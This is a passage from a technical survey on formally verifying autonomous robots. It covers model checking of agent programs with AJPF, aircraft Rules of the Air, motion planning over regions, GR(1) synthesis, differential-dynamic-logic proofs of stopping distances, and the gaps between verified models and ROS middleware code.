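Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for agent programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed for Java programs. Because Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, AJPF can execute the agent's actual program in a modified Java virtual machine that explores every branch. With this approach, called program model checking, engineers don't have to build a separate model of the agent, and the program that passes the check can be the one that runs on the robot.

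Engineers still have to model the agent's surroundings. The simplest model supplies perceptions at random, and AJPF explores both what happens when each perception arrives and what happens when it doesn't. If the delivery robot can perceive a person, a blocked corridor and a low battery, it may receive any of eight combinations each time. The result then covers every pattern of sensor reports, including patterns that no real building would produce. Engineers can add assumptions to exclude those. According to Fisher and colleagues, the search is feasible because an agent usually bases its choices on yes-or-no alerts, such as whether a threshold has been reached, rather than on exact sensor values.

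Properties are written in LTL with four additions: B for beliefs, G for goals, I for intentions and A for actions. Since G now stands for goals, "always" becomes □ and "eventually" becomes ◊. One property for the delivery robot is

□(B *blocked*(*north*) → ¬A *drive*(*north*)),

which means that the robot never gives the command to drive down the north corridor while it believes that corridor to be blocked.

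Failed proofs can be as useful as successful ones. Fisher and colleagues tried to verify that a satellite would eventually return to its orbital path after leaving it. The attempt exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move to a new position arrived while the satellite was correcting its course, and the agent tried to go to both places at once.

### Right choices and wrong beliefs

Conventional verification aims to show that bad things never happen. Fisher and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for an agent in the open world, because no model of the world is precise enough to predict every effect of an action. They propose verifying instead that the agent never chooses an option it *believes* will lead to something bad. Their second reason is that we judge people similarly. We regard someone as acting safely if they consider the information they have and competently choose what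 seems the safest option.

Suppose the delivery robot takes its detour through the south corridor, where a technician is kneeling. The detector misses her, so the agent has no belief that anyone is there, and it drives in and hits her. The agent has obeyed the rule □(B *person*(*south*) → ¬A *drive*(*south*)), and the proof of that rule is still correct. If the detector instead reports somebody in an empty corridor and a faulty agent drives in anyway, the agent breaks the rule even though nobody is hurt.

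The proof is still useful after the accident because it rules out the possibility that the agent knowingly drove at a person, so the investigators can concentrate on the detector. To reach conclusions about the world, Fisher and colleagues add assumptions about the sensors and motors. They verified that a robot searching for earthquake survivors never believes it can leave an area unless it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If the sensors and motor control work correctly, the robot either finds the survivor or the area really is empty. Showing that a learned detector is accurate enough requires separate evidence.

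The comparison with people has a weakness. Pilots must pass eyesight tests as well as show good judgement, but a robot could satisfy a rule about its beliefs vacuously by never consulting its detector. The specification must therefore also require the robot to consult it.

The general principle is hard to formalise too. Fisher and colleagues write it as

B(φ → ◊*bad*) → □¬Iφ.

The requirement "if the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend φ" is too strict if taken literally. A robot that had once believed that entering the south corridor would cause a collision could never intend to enter it again, even after everyone had left. The formula □(B(φ → ◊*bad*) → ¬Iφ) forbids the intention only while the agent holds the belief. In AJPF, B checks for an entry in the belief database, so an engineer would probably replace the prediction with a simple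 belief such as *unsafe*(*south*). The proof would then depend on the agent adding and removing that belief at the right times.

### Three rules of the air

Unmanned aircraft are the most detailed test of this approach. A human pilot must follow the Rules of the Air, so a regulator might ask for evidence that a program makes the same decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) formalised three of the British rules for an agent with 44 plans:

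- An aircraft that meets another head-on turns right: □(B *approaching* → B *direction*(*right*)).
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise: □((B *change heading* ∧ B *near aerodrome* ∧ ¬B *told otherwise*) → ¬B *direction*(*right*)).
- An aircraft doesn't taxi without permission: □(B *taxiing* → B *clearance*).

The agent satisfied all three rules. A simpler version of the controller was also checked with SPIN, a conventional model checker. SPIN needed milliseconds for each rule, while AJPF needed minutes or hours.

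The first two rules conflict if an aircraft near an aerodrome has to change heading as another aircraft approaches. An agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never holds all the beliefs in their conditions at once. This agent gives priority to avoiding the other aircraft. The researchers removed that priority as a test. The aircraft then began to turn right before turning left, and AJPF reported a violation of the first rule.

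The first formula can detect a turn in the wrong direction but not a failure to respond to the sensor's alert. In the plans that Webster and colleagues print, the agent adds the belief *approaching* only after it has set its direction to the right. An agent that ignored the alert would never add that belief, so it would satisfy the formula vacuously.

A longer report on the same work, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), measures the effect of missing beliefs. It keeps the same rule for choosing a direction but models a sensor that recognises an oncoming aircraft 95% of the time. PRISM calculated that the unmanned aircraft would respond correctly throughout 87% of runs. The figure is probably lower than 95% because a run can contain several encounters, and one missed detection is enough for the run to count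 as incorrect.

### From three rules to twenty-three properties

The 2014 study extended the work to 23 properties. Seven came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot. The agent, called the Executive, communicated with seven subsystems, including a route planner, a fuel sensor and a detector for other aircraft. For the proofs, Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate.

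| Requirement | Formula, simplified | What the proof leaves to other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right when meeting an aircraft head-on | □(B *intruder* → ◊B *emergency avoid*) | The planner's avoidance route goes to the right |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B *taxiing* → B *clearance*) | The planner's routes stay within the clearance |
| Do not set off for an aerodrome in poor visibility without radio contact | □(*conditions* → □B *at ramp*) | The weather information is correct |
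| Pay attention to air traffic control | □◊B *polled ATC* | The radio subsystem passes on new instructions |
| Check the fuel before taxiing | □(A *start taxi route* → B *fuel level*) | The reported level is current |

Some of these formulas differ from the rules behind them. The head-on formula omits the direction of the turn and any deadline, so an agent that began its emergency manoeuvre after the collision would satisfy it. The weather formula is too strict because an aircraft at the ramp with a bad forecast must stay there forever, even if the fog lifts an hour later. The air traffic control formula requires the agent to look for new information, but an agent that polled the radio once and kept the belief that it had done so forever would also satisfy it. The formula works here because the Executive regularly deletes its beliefs about polling.

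The most useful result came from checking that the Executive would eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted the belief at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. Flight simulation had missed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

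After the researchers corrected the plan, AJPF verified the property in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds. It explored 365 new states, about one every 20 seconds. Ingrand's tools built more than 10,000 state classes a second for his drone, although the two kinds of state are not equivalent. AJPF executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions, or 4.6 million per new state, because it runs the whole interpreter between choices.

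### What the simulator added

Random alerts contain no distances, so they can't be used to check that an aircraft stays at least 500 feet from another. To check this rule, Webster and colleagues gave AJPF a simple model of two aircraft with positions, speeds and headings. The model adds the belief *separation unsafe* exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet. They then checked □¬B *separation unsafe*, which means that the agent never holds this belief. The property held for about a thousand sensor ranges between 16,700 and 20,000 feet.

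They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model's aircraft changed heading instantly, whereas the simulated one turned gradually. Adding a turn rate of 0.83° per second reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the property still held for all the sensor ranges. The model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet. If the error were the same in other runs, a separation of 550 feet in the model would correspond to about 440 feet in the simulator, which would break the rule.

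The more realistic model also covered fewer situations, as it included only a single intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude. Webster and colleagues point out that with added realism the model checker can reach fewer agent states, since some alerts may never occur. They recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

### Robots without explicit beliefs

Many robots don't make decisions through explicit beliefs. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neural and other non-symbolic designs remain common in robotics, and Gwendolen appears in only a few of the dozens of case studies that Luckcuck and colleagues list. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no entry *blocked*(*north*) for AJPF to inspect. If an engineer described the network's behaviour in terms of beliefs, a proof about that description would not apply to the network.

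One reply is that only the most important decisions need explicit reasons. The Executive requests a route from the planner and decides whether to fly it, but does not calculate routes or move the aircraft's control surfaces. A similar agent could supervise a learned planner, and the Safe-ROS framework uses a verified agent as a robot's safety function. In the delivery robot, a network might propose the south corridor, and the agent would approve the route only if it believed the corridor was clear. If the proposals fall into a small number of types, AJPF can check the agent's response to each type without analysing the network.

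This works only if the network can't send commands to the motors without the agent's approval. The agent also needs information that doesn't share the network's errors. If both rely on the same detector and it misses the technician at the socket, both will be missing the same information. The belief *person*(*south*) also doesn't contain the distance, speed or braking force needed to calculate whether a moving robot can stop in time after the agent withdraws its approval.

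## From discrete plans to continuous motion

For an agent that approves a trip to the south corridor, the trip is a single step. For the motors it is a long series of small changes in speed. On a straight line, the delivery robot obeys the differential equations

*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*,

where *x* is its position, *v* its speed and *a* its acceleration, and the prime stands for the rate of change. Every 0.1 s the controller chooses a new *a* between −2 and 1 m/s². It can't choose *x* or *v* directly, so a plan that is correct as a sequence of rooms may still require a motion that the robot can't perform.

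A hybrid system is a model that contains both discrete decisions and continuous motion, and its runs alternate between the two. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s and the controller decides to brake. This decision instantly sets the acceleration *a* to −2 m/s². The robot then moves according to the equations for 0.1 s, slowing to 1.8 m/s and travelling 0.19 m, before the controller decides again.

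Researchers prove properties of such systems in two main ways. They can divide the space into regions, plan over the regions, and supply a controller for each planned step. Or they can prove a theorem about the decisions and the equations together.

### Planning over regions

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) divides a robot's workspace into convex polygons called cells. Each cell has a proposition that is true only while the robot is in that cell, so exactly one is true at any time. The cells are the states of a transition system, with transitions between neighbouring cells. A planner finds a suitable sequence of cells. A feedback controller then drives the robot from each cell into the next, computing each command from the robot's current state.

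Suppose a cell is a rectangle 2 m long and the plan requires the robot to leave it on the right. If *y* is the robot's distance from the cell's centre line, in metres, the controller can command the velocity

(0.5, −*y*) m/s.

The robot then moves right at 0.5 m/s while drifting back towards the centre line. From any starting point inside the cell, it crosses the right-hand edge within 4 s without touching another edge. The planner can therefore ignore where in the cell the robot is.

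The controllers must satisfy a simulation condition. Let *R* be a relation that pairs each cell *q* with the robot states *s* inside it. If *R* pairs *q* with *s* and the plan contains the step *q* → *q*′, the controller must drive the robot from *s* to a state that *R* pairs with *q*′ without entering any other cell. If every planned step meets this condition, the robot visits the cells in the planned order. Its trace is then the same as the plan's, so both satisfy the same LTL formulas. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) describes this transfer from the discrete plan to continuous motion as critical to its approach.

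The condition guarantees that every planned step has a matching motion, but the robot may also be capable of motions that no plan contains, so it might still be able to do a task when the planner finds no solution. A bisimulation, in which each side can match every step of the other, excludes this possibility but is harder to obtain.

### A turn the robot cannot make

Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a robot model in which the controller sets the velocity directly. The delivery robot doesn't fit this model. Suppose it enters a 1 m long corridor cell at 2 m/s, and the next planned step is a right turn into room 12. It needs up to 1.2 m to stop, so it may overshoot into the next cell. If that cell belongs to the laboratory, the robot violates G ¬*laboratory* even though its plan satisfies the formula.

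The simulation condition fails because robots in the same cell can have different options. A robot can make the turn at 0.5 m/s but not at 2 m/s. The engineer can repair the model by including speed in the regions, so that one state is "cell 7, at no more than 1 m/s". The planner must then slow the robot down in an earlier cell. Four speed bands multiply the size of the model by four, and eight heading bands multiply it by another eight.

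Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed a more tolerant condition, approximate simulation, which lets the robot deviate from the plan by up to a fixed distance δ. The relation *R* pairs a planned position *z* with a real position *x* only if they are at most δ apart, and the controller must keep the pair in *R* however *z* moves. The error therefore can't accumulate over a long trip.

For example, suppose the robot's actual velocity always stays within 0.1 m/s of the commanded velocity, and the controller commands the planned velocity plus a correction towards *z* of 0.5 m/s per metre of position error. At a position error of 0.2 m, the correction is 0.1 m/s, which is enough to cancel the largest velocity error. The position error therefore never exceeds δ = 0.2 m if it starts below that.

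The planner must then keep the planned path at least 0.2 m further from every obstacle. A round robot 0.6 m across has 0.3 m of sideways freedom in a doorway 0.9 m wide. The extra clearance on both sides requires 0.4 m, so the planner treats the doorway as closed. Doubling the correction halves δ to 0.1 m, and the planner can then use the doorway, provided that the motors can follow the stronger commands.

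### Computing a strategy

If the robot's route doesn't depend on events in the building, a planner can use a method that *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes as closely related to model checking. A program translates the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts a trace if reading it takes the machine through an accepting state infinitely often. The program then combines the automaton with the transition system, so each combined state records the robot's cell and its progress on the task. It searches the result for a lasso, a path that leads to a cycle containing an accepting state. For a robot that must keep returning to two collection points, the lasso is the trip from the charger to the first point, then an endless loop between the two points.

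When people and doors can interfere, a robot needs more than a fixed route. It needs a strategy that responds to everything its surroundings may do, as in a game against an opponent. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) gives the complexity of synthesizing such a strategy for general LTL as doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This worst-case bound grows extremely fast. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for *n* = 3 and about 4 billion for *n* = 5.

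Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoid this cost by restricting the formulas to a form known as generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1). A specification has the form φₑ → φₛ, where φₑ is the assumption about the environment and φₛ is the requirement on the robot. Each side has three parts, here with examples for the delivery robot. (G again means "always", as in LTL.)

| Part | Environment | Robot |
|---|---|---|
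| Initial condition | The charger is free | The robot is at the charger |
| Allowed steps, each G(…) | A low battery stays low until the robot charges | The robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell |
| Recurring goals, each G F(…) | The charger is free again and again | The robot visits each collection point again and again |

The formulas for steps can refer to both the current state and the next one. The robot senses before it acts, so its next move may depend on the next sensor values.

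The recharging rule G(*low* → F *charging*) doesn't fit this form as written, but it does with one extra proposition, *owed*, as memory. It becomes true when the battery is low and the robot isn't charging, and stays true until the robot charges:

G(X *owed* ↔ ((*owed* ∨ X *low*) ∧ ¬X *charging*)).

The recurring goal G F ¬*owed* then has the same effect as the rule, if *owed* starts with the correct value. Some requirements still cannot be expressed, such as F G *parked*, which means that the robot eventually parks and never moves again. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that this matters little in practice, since they could express or translate most specifications they encountered.

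Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar gave an algorithm for GR(1) synthesis whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of states, which removes the doubly exponential dependence on the formula. A state is a permitted combination of truth values. With 20 cells, one action that can be on or off, and three yes-or-no sensors, the delivery robot has 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 states. Each further sensor still doubles the number of states and multiplies the bound on the running time by eight. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017) identifies a subclass of GR(1) problems that split into smaller independent problems, which computers can solve in parallel.

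The assumption φₑ can decide whether the specification is realizable. If φₑ allows someone to occupy the charger forever, the specification is unrealizable and the program produces no controller. If φₑ requires the charger to become free infinitely often, the robot can wait in the neighbouring cell and enter as soon as the charger is free. But if the person never leaves, φₑ is false and the specification holds vacuously. A strategy may also satisfy the specification by making φₑ false itself. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also assume perfect sensors and a fully known workspace.

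### Proving decisions and motion together

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) models systems without dividing space into regions. Its models are hybrid programs, which contain differential equations alongside ordinary program statements.

| Hybrid program | Effect |
|---|---|
| *a* := 1 | Set *a* to 1 |
| *a* := * | Set *a* to any real number |
| ?*F* | Continue only if *F* is true |
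| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| {*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a* & *F*} | Follow the equations for any length of time during which *F* stays true |

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. Safety theorems mostly use [α]φ, and reachability theorems mostly use ⟨α⟩φ.

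Suppose a stationary obstacle lies straight ahead at distance *d*. The robot can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *B*, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. One control cycle is

(*a* := −*B* ∪ (?*safe* ; *a* := *A*)) ; *t* := 0 ; {*d*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *v* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ ε}.

The robot may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the condition *safe* is true. The restriction *v* ≥ 0 prevents the brakes from driving it backwards, and *t* ≤ ε forces the controller to run again in time. Without that limit, the program would allow runs in which the robot accelerates forever. The safety theorem has the form

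*start* → [*cycle**] *d* > 0.

What remains is to find a suitable condition *safe*.

### The stopping distance

Suppose the controller decides to accelerate and then, at its next decision, has to brake. The distance it needs has two parts:

1. During the cycle, the robot travels ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *A*ε. For the delivery robot, this is 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205 m, and the speed rises from 2 to 2.1 m/s.
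2. Braking from a speed *u* takes *u*/*B* seconds and *u*²/(2*B*) metres. From 2.1 m/s, the delivery robot needs 4.41/4 = 1.1025 m.

The total is about 1.31 m. To obtain the general formula, expand the braking distance:

(*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*B*) = *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B*)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

Adding the distance travelled during the cycle gives the condition *safe*:

*d* > *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

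This is more than the 1.2 m the robot needs to stop in the earlier examples, because those assumed a constant speed until the brakes engage. Here the robot may accelerate for the whole cycle.

### Where the loop invariant enters

The program can repeat its cycle any number of times, so a prover can't check the cycles one by one. It needs a loop invariant, which every cycle preserves and which implies the desired property. The property itself, *d* > 0, is not an invariant. A robot 0.5 m from a wall and driving at 2 m/s satisfies it, but will hit the wall even if it brakes at once. The invariant that works is

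*d* > *v*²/(2*B*),

which means that the robot can still stop in time. It implies *d* > 0, because *v*²/(2*B*) is never negative. The remaining task is to show that a cycle preserves it.

Define the margin *m* = *d* − *v*²/(2*B*). Its rate of change follows from the equations of motion:

*m*′ = −*v* − *va*/*B* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*B*).

If the robot brakes, *a* = −*B* and *m*′ = 0. The distance available and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. If the robot accelerates, it loses 1 + *A*/*B* metres of margin for each metre travelled. Over a full cycle, the loss is (*A*/*B* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*), which is the second term of *safe*. The condition therefore permits acceleration only if some margin will be left at the end of the cycle.

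Suppose the delivery robot is 1.35 m from a cupboard and moving at 2 m/s. It may accelerate, because it needs only 1.31 m to do so safely. After 0.1 s it is 1.145 m away and moving at 2.1 m/s. Accelerating again would require about 1.43 m, so it brakes and stops about 4 cm from the cupboard. The proof covers every moment of this run, unlike the distance readings in the STL example, because a hybrid program may stop following its equations at any time up to ε.

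### The obstacle-avoidance proofs

Mitsch and colleagues prove this condition for a robot that drives in circular arcs on a plane. Their model follows the dynamic window algorithm, which first selects the combinations of forward and turning speed that let the robot stop in time and then chooses the one that makes the best progress. They prove that every combination selected in the first step is safe, so the choice in the second step can't cause a collision. The result also applies to robots with other planners if a runtime check (they use ModelPlex) rejects every choice that violates the conditions.

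In each cycle, the model selects an arbitrary obstacle position and tests it against the condition. A proof for an arbitrary obstacle covers the nearest one, so the model doesn't have to include a program for finding it. The robot's curved paths are harder because describing them exactly involves sines and cosines, and arithmetic with these functions is undecidable in general. Mitsch and colleagues instead treat the two components of the robot's direction as extra variables with their own differential equations. They then prove that within any cycle the robot stays inside a square that surrounds its previous position and whose size depends on the distance travelled.

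A robot can't prevent every collision with something that moves, since a person can walk into it even when it stands still. The proofs therefore cover four definitions of safety, each with its own assumptions. The last column gives the shortest distance at which the delivery robot may still accelerate when travelling at 2 m/s, if people move at up to 1.5 m/s, react within 0.5 s and slow down at 2 m/s².

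| Definition | What the robot guarantees | Assumptions about obstacles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | 1.3 m |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They have a known maximum speed | 3.0 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops far enough away for the obstacle to stop | They also have a known reaction time and braking ability | 4.3 m |
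| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety for obstacles within its field of view | As for passive safety; those outside the view must keep clear | 3.0 m |

Passive safety needs more distance because a person may walk towards the robot during the 1.15 s the robot takes to accelerate for one cycle and then stop. Even then, the robot may halt just round a corner, where someone hurrying can't avoid it. Passive friendly safety addresses this problem with a theorem that uses both forms of dL formula. The theorem shows that after every run of the robot, there is at least one run in which the obstacle stops without a collision, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will stop in time.

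Passive orientation safety also requires a turning robot to be able to stop before it leaves the field of view it had when it chose the turn, because otherwise it could drive into space it hadn't seen. With a 60° field of view, the delivery robot travelling at 2 m/s could accelerate into a curve only if the curve's radius were more than about 1.25 m.

Further theorems relax the basic model's simplifying assumptions. One covers brakes and motors that deliver less than the commanded force. On the wet floor where the brakes achieve only 1.6 m/s², the static distance rises from 1.31 m to 1.58 m. Others cover bounded errors in measured position and speed, or obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions.

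Another theorem gives each obstacle its own maximum speed, which matters in doorways. Suppose the delivery robot has 0.25 m of clearance to the doorposts. Under the static condition, it may accelerate or choose a new curve while moving at up to 0.73 m/s. (Mitsch and colleagues give 0.85 m/s for a robot with the same motors and brakes but a control cycle of 0.05 s.) If the model assumes that every obstacle, including the doorposts, can move at 1.5 m/s, the limit falls to about 0.02 m/s. Setting only the doorposts' maximum speed to zero restores the robot's limit to 0.73 m/s and leaves the maximum speed for people at 1.5 m/s.

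Safety theorems don't show that the robot makes any progress, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that it has a way to pass through an intersection where another vehicle may cross. They have to assume that the other vehicle never drives below a minimum speed, since one that parks in the intersection could block the robot forever. The version with a deadline is worded as a claim that at least one run meets the deadline, but its formula uses [ ] and therefore covers all runs.

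KeYmaera performed 85% of the proof steps automatically, and most of the manual steps were simple arithmetic. However, this percentage understates the human contribution, because people also had to supply the invariants. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), Platzer lists other systems verified with the same method, including lane controllers for cars, collision avoidance for aircraft and the European Train Control System. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) adds the logic to another prover.

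### Size, automation and conservatism

Region methods are highly automatic once the engineer has a partition and suitable controllers, but they become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With ten intervals per dimension, a position on a floor requires 100 regions, and position, heading and speed together require 10,000. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a velocity, would require 10¹⁴. The planner must then combine these regions with the states of the task.

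In *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out that theorem proving avoids this state explosion. However, the prover must eventually decide formulas about real numbers, and general procedures for this can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Mitsch and colleagues had to remove variables and terms by hand to keep the arithmetic manageable.

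Both approaches may reject safe behaviour. A region planner rejects a step that fails from even one state in the region. To simplify the arithmetic, the basic dL condition requires the full distance along at least one coordinate axis. An obstacle on the diagonal can therefore force the delivery robot to brake from up to 1.85 m away, instead of 1.31 m. The basic condition also ignores the shape of the path. In one of Mitsch and colleagues' examples, a robot drives at 4 m/s round a circle with a circumference of 2 m. The condition requires 4 m of clearance for a one-second cycle, although the robot never gets more than 0.64 m from its starting point. The same paper proves a less restrictive condition based on the distance to the path, but this required a more detailed model and a new proof.

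Recent work on scaling mostly avoids building the full combination of regions and tasks. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes planners that look only a limited distance ahead or explore randomly chosen positions. These planners can handle larger problems but often give weaker guarantees of finding a solution when one exists.

Other planners use optimisation to maximise the robustness of an STL formula. For "reach the charger within 30 s", an exact encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each moment at which the robot might arrive. Checking once per second requires 31 variables, and checking every 0.1 s control cycle requires 301. If the equations and constraints are linear or convex, a solver can find the global optimum, but the time it needs rises steeply with the number of variables. Smooth approximations avoid these variables and work for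 robots with more dimensions, but the solver needs a good first guess and may find only a local optimum.

A newer approach plans over a graph of convex regions and chooses the route and the exact path together. The planner first drops the requirement that each region be either on the route or off it, solves the easier continuous problem, and rounds the answer, which often gives a nearly optimal route. In 2025, Lin and colleagues added time bounds to this method so it can handle deadlines in STL.

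Control barrier functions are closer to the invariants of dL. A barrier function *h* is zero or positive in safe states, and the controller must prevent it from falling too quickly as it approaches zero. For the delivery robot, *h* can be the margin *m*. If *h* may fall at a rate of at most 2*h* per second, the equation for *m*′ gives the limit

*a* ≤ *B*(2*h*/*v* − 1).

At 2 m/s and 2 m from an obstacle, *h* is 1 m and the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 1.5 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully. A controller can compute this limit quickly while the robot drives, and the robot moves more smoothly than it would if it could only choose between full acceleration and full braking. But the condition assumes continuous control, so a controller that decides every 0.1 s needs an extra margin, which the dL condition already includes. Finding a valid barrier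 function for a robot with limited acceleration and braking is still an open problem in general. Standard barrier functions also support only part of STL and can't directly handle requirements joined by "or".

Many current systems therefore layer several methods. A region planner could choose the delivery robot's route, and the waypoint theorem of Mitsch and colleagues could justify each straight segment, provided the robot stops between segments. A proof that includes acceleration and reaction time would then support the simulation condition. The guarantee would still apply to a hybrid program rather than to the compiled code on the robot. Tools such as VeriPhy aim to close this gap.

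## From the verified model to the running software

In the hybrid program used in the stopping-distance proof, the brakes respond as soon as the controller decides to use them. On a real robot, one program measures the distance, another makes the decision and a third drives the motors. These programs exchange messages, and both the programs and the messages can differ from the model.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) for this exchange. Despite its name, ROS is a framework that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. A ROS system consists of nodes, which are separate programs with one job each. A node publishes messages on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. When a message arrives, ROS runs a function called a callback in the receiving node. In the delivery robot, a detector node could publish the distance to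 the nearest obstacle, a controller node could read it and publish a command, and a motor node could carry out the command.

### What the model leaves out

| Difference | In a typical model | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Message loss and queueing | Every message arrives at once | Commands wait in a queue, and ROS drops some when it is full |
| Scheduling | The controller runs every 0.1 s | The controller's callback waits for a map update to finish |
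| Number rounding | Numbers are exact | A distance of 1.306 m becomes 1.31 m |
| Hand-written callbacks | *d* is the distance in metres | The callback stores centimetres |
| Library versions | The rules of execution never change | An update changes a default setting |

Suppose the controller publishes ten commands a second and the motor node can process only eight. The queue grows by two messages a second. If it has room for ten, it is full after five seconds, and each new command then waits about a second. A queue with room for one message shortens the wait, because ROS discards the older message when a newer one arrives. But if the controller sends a stop command only once, ROS may discard it before the motor node reads it.

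Rounding usually does less harm. At 2 m/s, the robot may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 1.3075 m away. If the true distance is 1.306 m, a sensor driver that rounds to the nearest centimetre reports 1.31 m, so the robot accelerates when it should brake and touches the obstacle at about 8 cm/s.

### A stop message that arrives 0.3 s late

In the cupboard example, the robot decided to brake at a distance of 1.145 m and a speed of 2.1 m/s, and it stopped in time. Suppose the brake command takes 0.3 s to reach the motors, which keep accelerating the robot at 1 m/s² in the meantime.

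1. During the delay, the robot travels 0.675 m and reaches 2.4 m/s.
2. It now has 0.47 m left, but it needs 1.44 m to stop.
3. It hits the cupboard at almost 2 m/s.

The robot no longer fits the model, in which a new decision takes effect within ε = 0.1 s. If the delay never exceeds 0.3 s, the engineer can fix this by setting ε to 0.4 s, which raises the minimum distance at which the robot may accelerate from 1.31 m to 2.32 m. However, an ordinary Linux system doesn't guarantee any bound on the delay.

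### Giving the middleware a semantics

Middleware is software that carries messages between programs. If it has a formal semantics, a model checker can include its delays and queues in the search. GenoM3, a framework from LAAS-CNRS, supports this. An engineer describes each component in GenoM3's specification language, and a template turns the description into code and links that code to the engineer's own algorithms. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes other templates that turn the same description into formal models in Fiacre or RT-BIP, so engineers don't have to write the models separately.

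In *On the Semantics of the GenoM3 Framework*, Foughali, Dal Zilio and Ingrand (2019) define the meaning of a GenoM3 component as a timed transition system, whose steps have time limits. They then prove the correctness of a translation into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Engineers can use such models to check properties like those Ingrand (2018) lists for a driverless shuttle, such as whether speed commands arrive on time and how long an emergency stop takes.

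The models also include the framework's rules for conflicting requests. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (2013) maps an earlier version of GenoM into BIP, a language for building systems from components. In the resulting model, a new request first interrupts any running service that is incompatible with it. If the delivery robot's charging and delivery services both command the wheels, a request to charge interrupts the delivery. A lock prevents two tasks from changing shared data at the same time.

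Engineers must still trust the templates, the algorithms inside the components, and the time limits they specify for those algorithms. If a path planner exceeds its limit on a crowded floor, the timed proof no longer applies.

ROS doesn't generate formal models of its nodes, so engineers have to build them. A timed automaton can represent the motor node's queue as a counter that rises every 0.1 s and falls every 0.125 s, and a model checker would find the overflow. AS2FM, a 2025 tool for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, translates state-machine descriptions of nodes, behaviour trees and the robot's surroundings into one probabilistic model. A statistical model checker then simulates random runs and estimates how often a property holds. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the model is. But a failure that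 occurs once in a million runs probably won't appear among them. The descriptions are also separate from the nodes' code, so someone has to check that they match it.

### Generating code from the model

Generating code automatically from the model avoids the mistakes engineers can make when translating it by hand. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) describes how RoboChart's tools generate code for simulators and physical robots from the same diagrams that they translate into a formal semantics. The checker and the robot therefore receive different translations of one diagram, and an error in either translation can invalidate the verification result.

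Timing is a likely source of disagreement between the model and the software. In RoboChart, a transition with a time condition and no event occurs as soon as the condition becomes true. A program that tests its conditions in cycles of 0.1 s can be up to 0.1 s late, which is why RoboSim models these cycles explicitly. Pajic, Park and colleagues warn in *Automatic Software Verification for High-Confidence Cyber-Physical Systems* that code generators may also apply optimisations that affect the controller's state, so a variable in the code may no longer match any variable in the model.

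A proof about the generator can reduce this risk. In *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees*, Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023) define RoboChart's semantics in the theorem prover Isabelle, whose code generator translates definitions into Haskell and preserves their meaning. However, they translated each diagram into Isabelle by hand. The resulting program is an animation in which a user supplies the sensor events, not a robot controller. If the diagram leaves a choice open, the program uses a fixed order of priority. Ye and colleagues used FDR to check that the animated scenarios were trace refinements of RoboChart's CSP semantics, but this check covers only those scenarios.

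HIPPO avoids the problem by executing the checked model itself. With either method, engineers must still trust the compiler or execution engine, the hand-written functions that read sensors and command motors, and the middleware beneath those functions.

### A proof that reaches machine code

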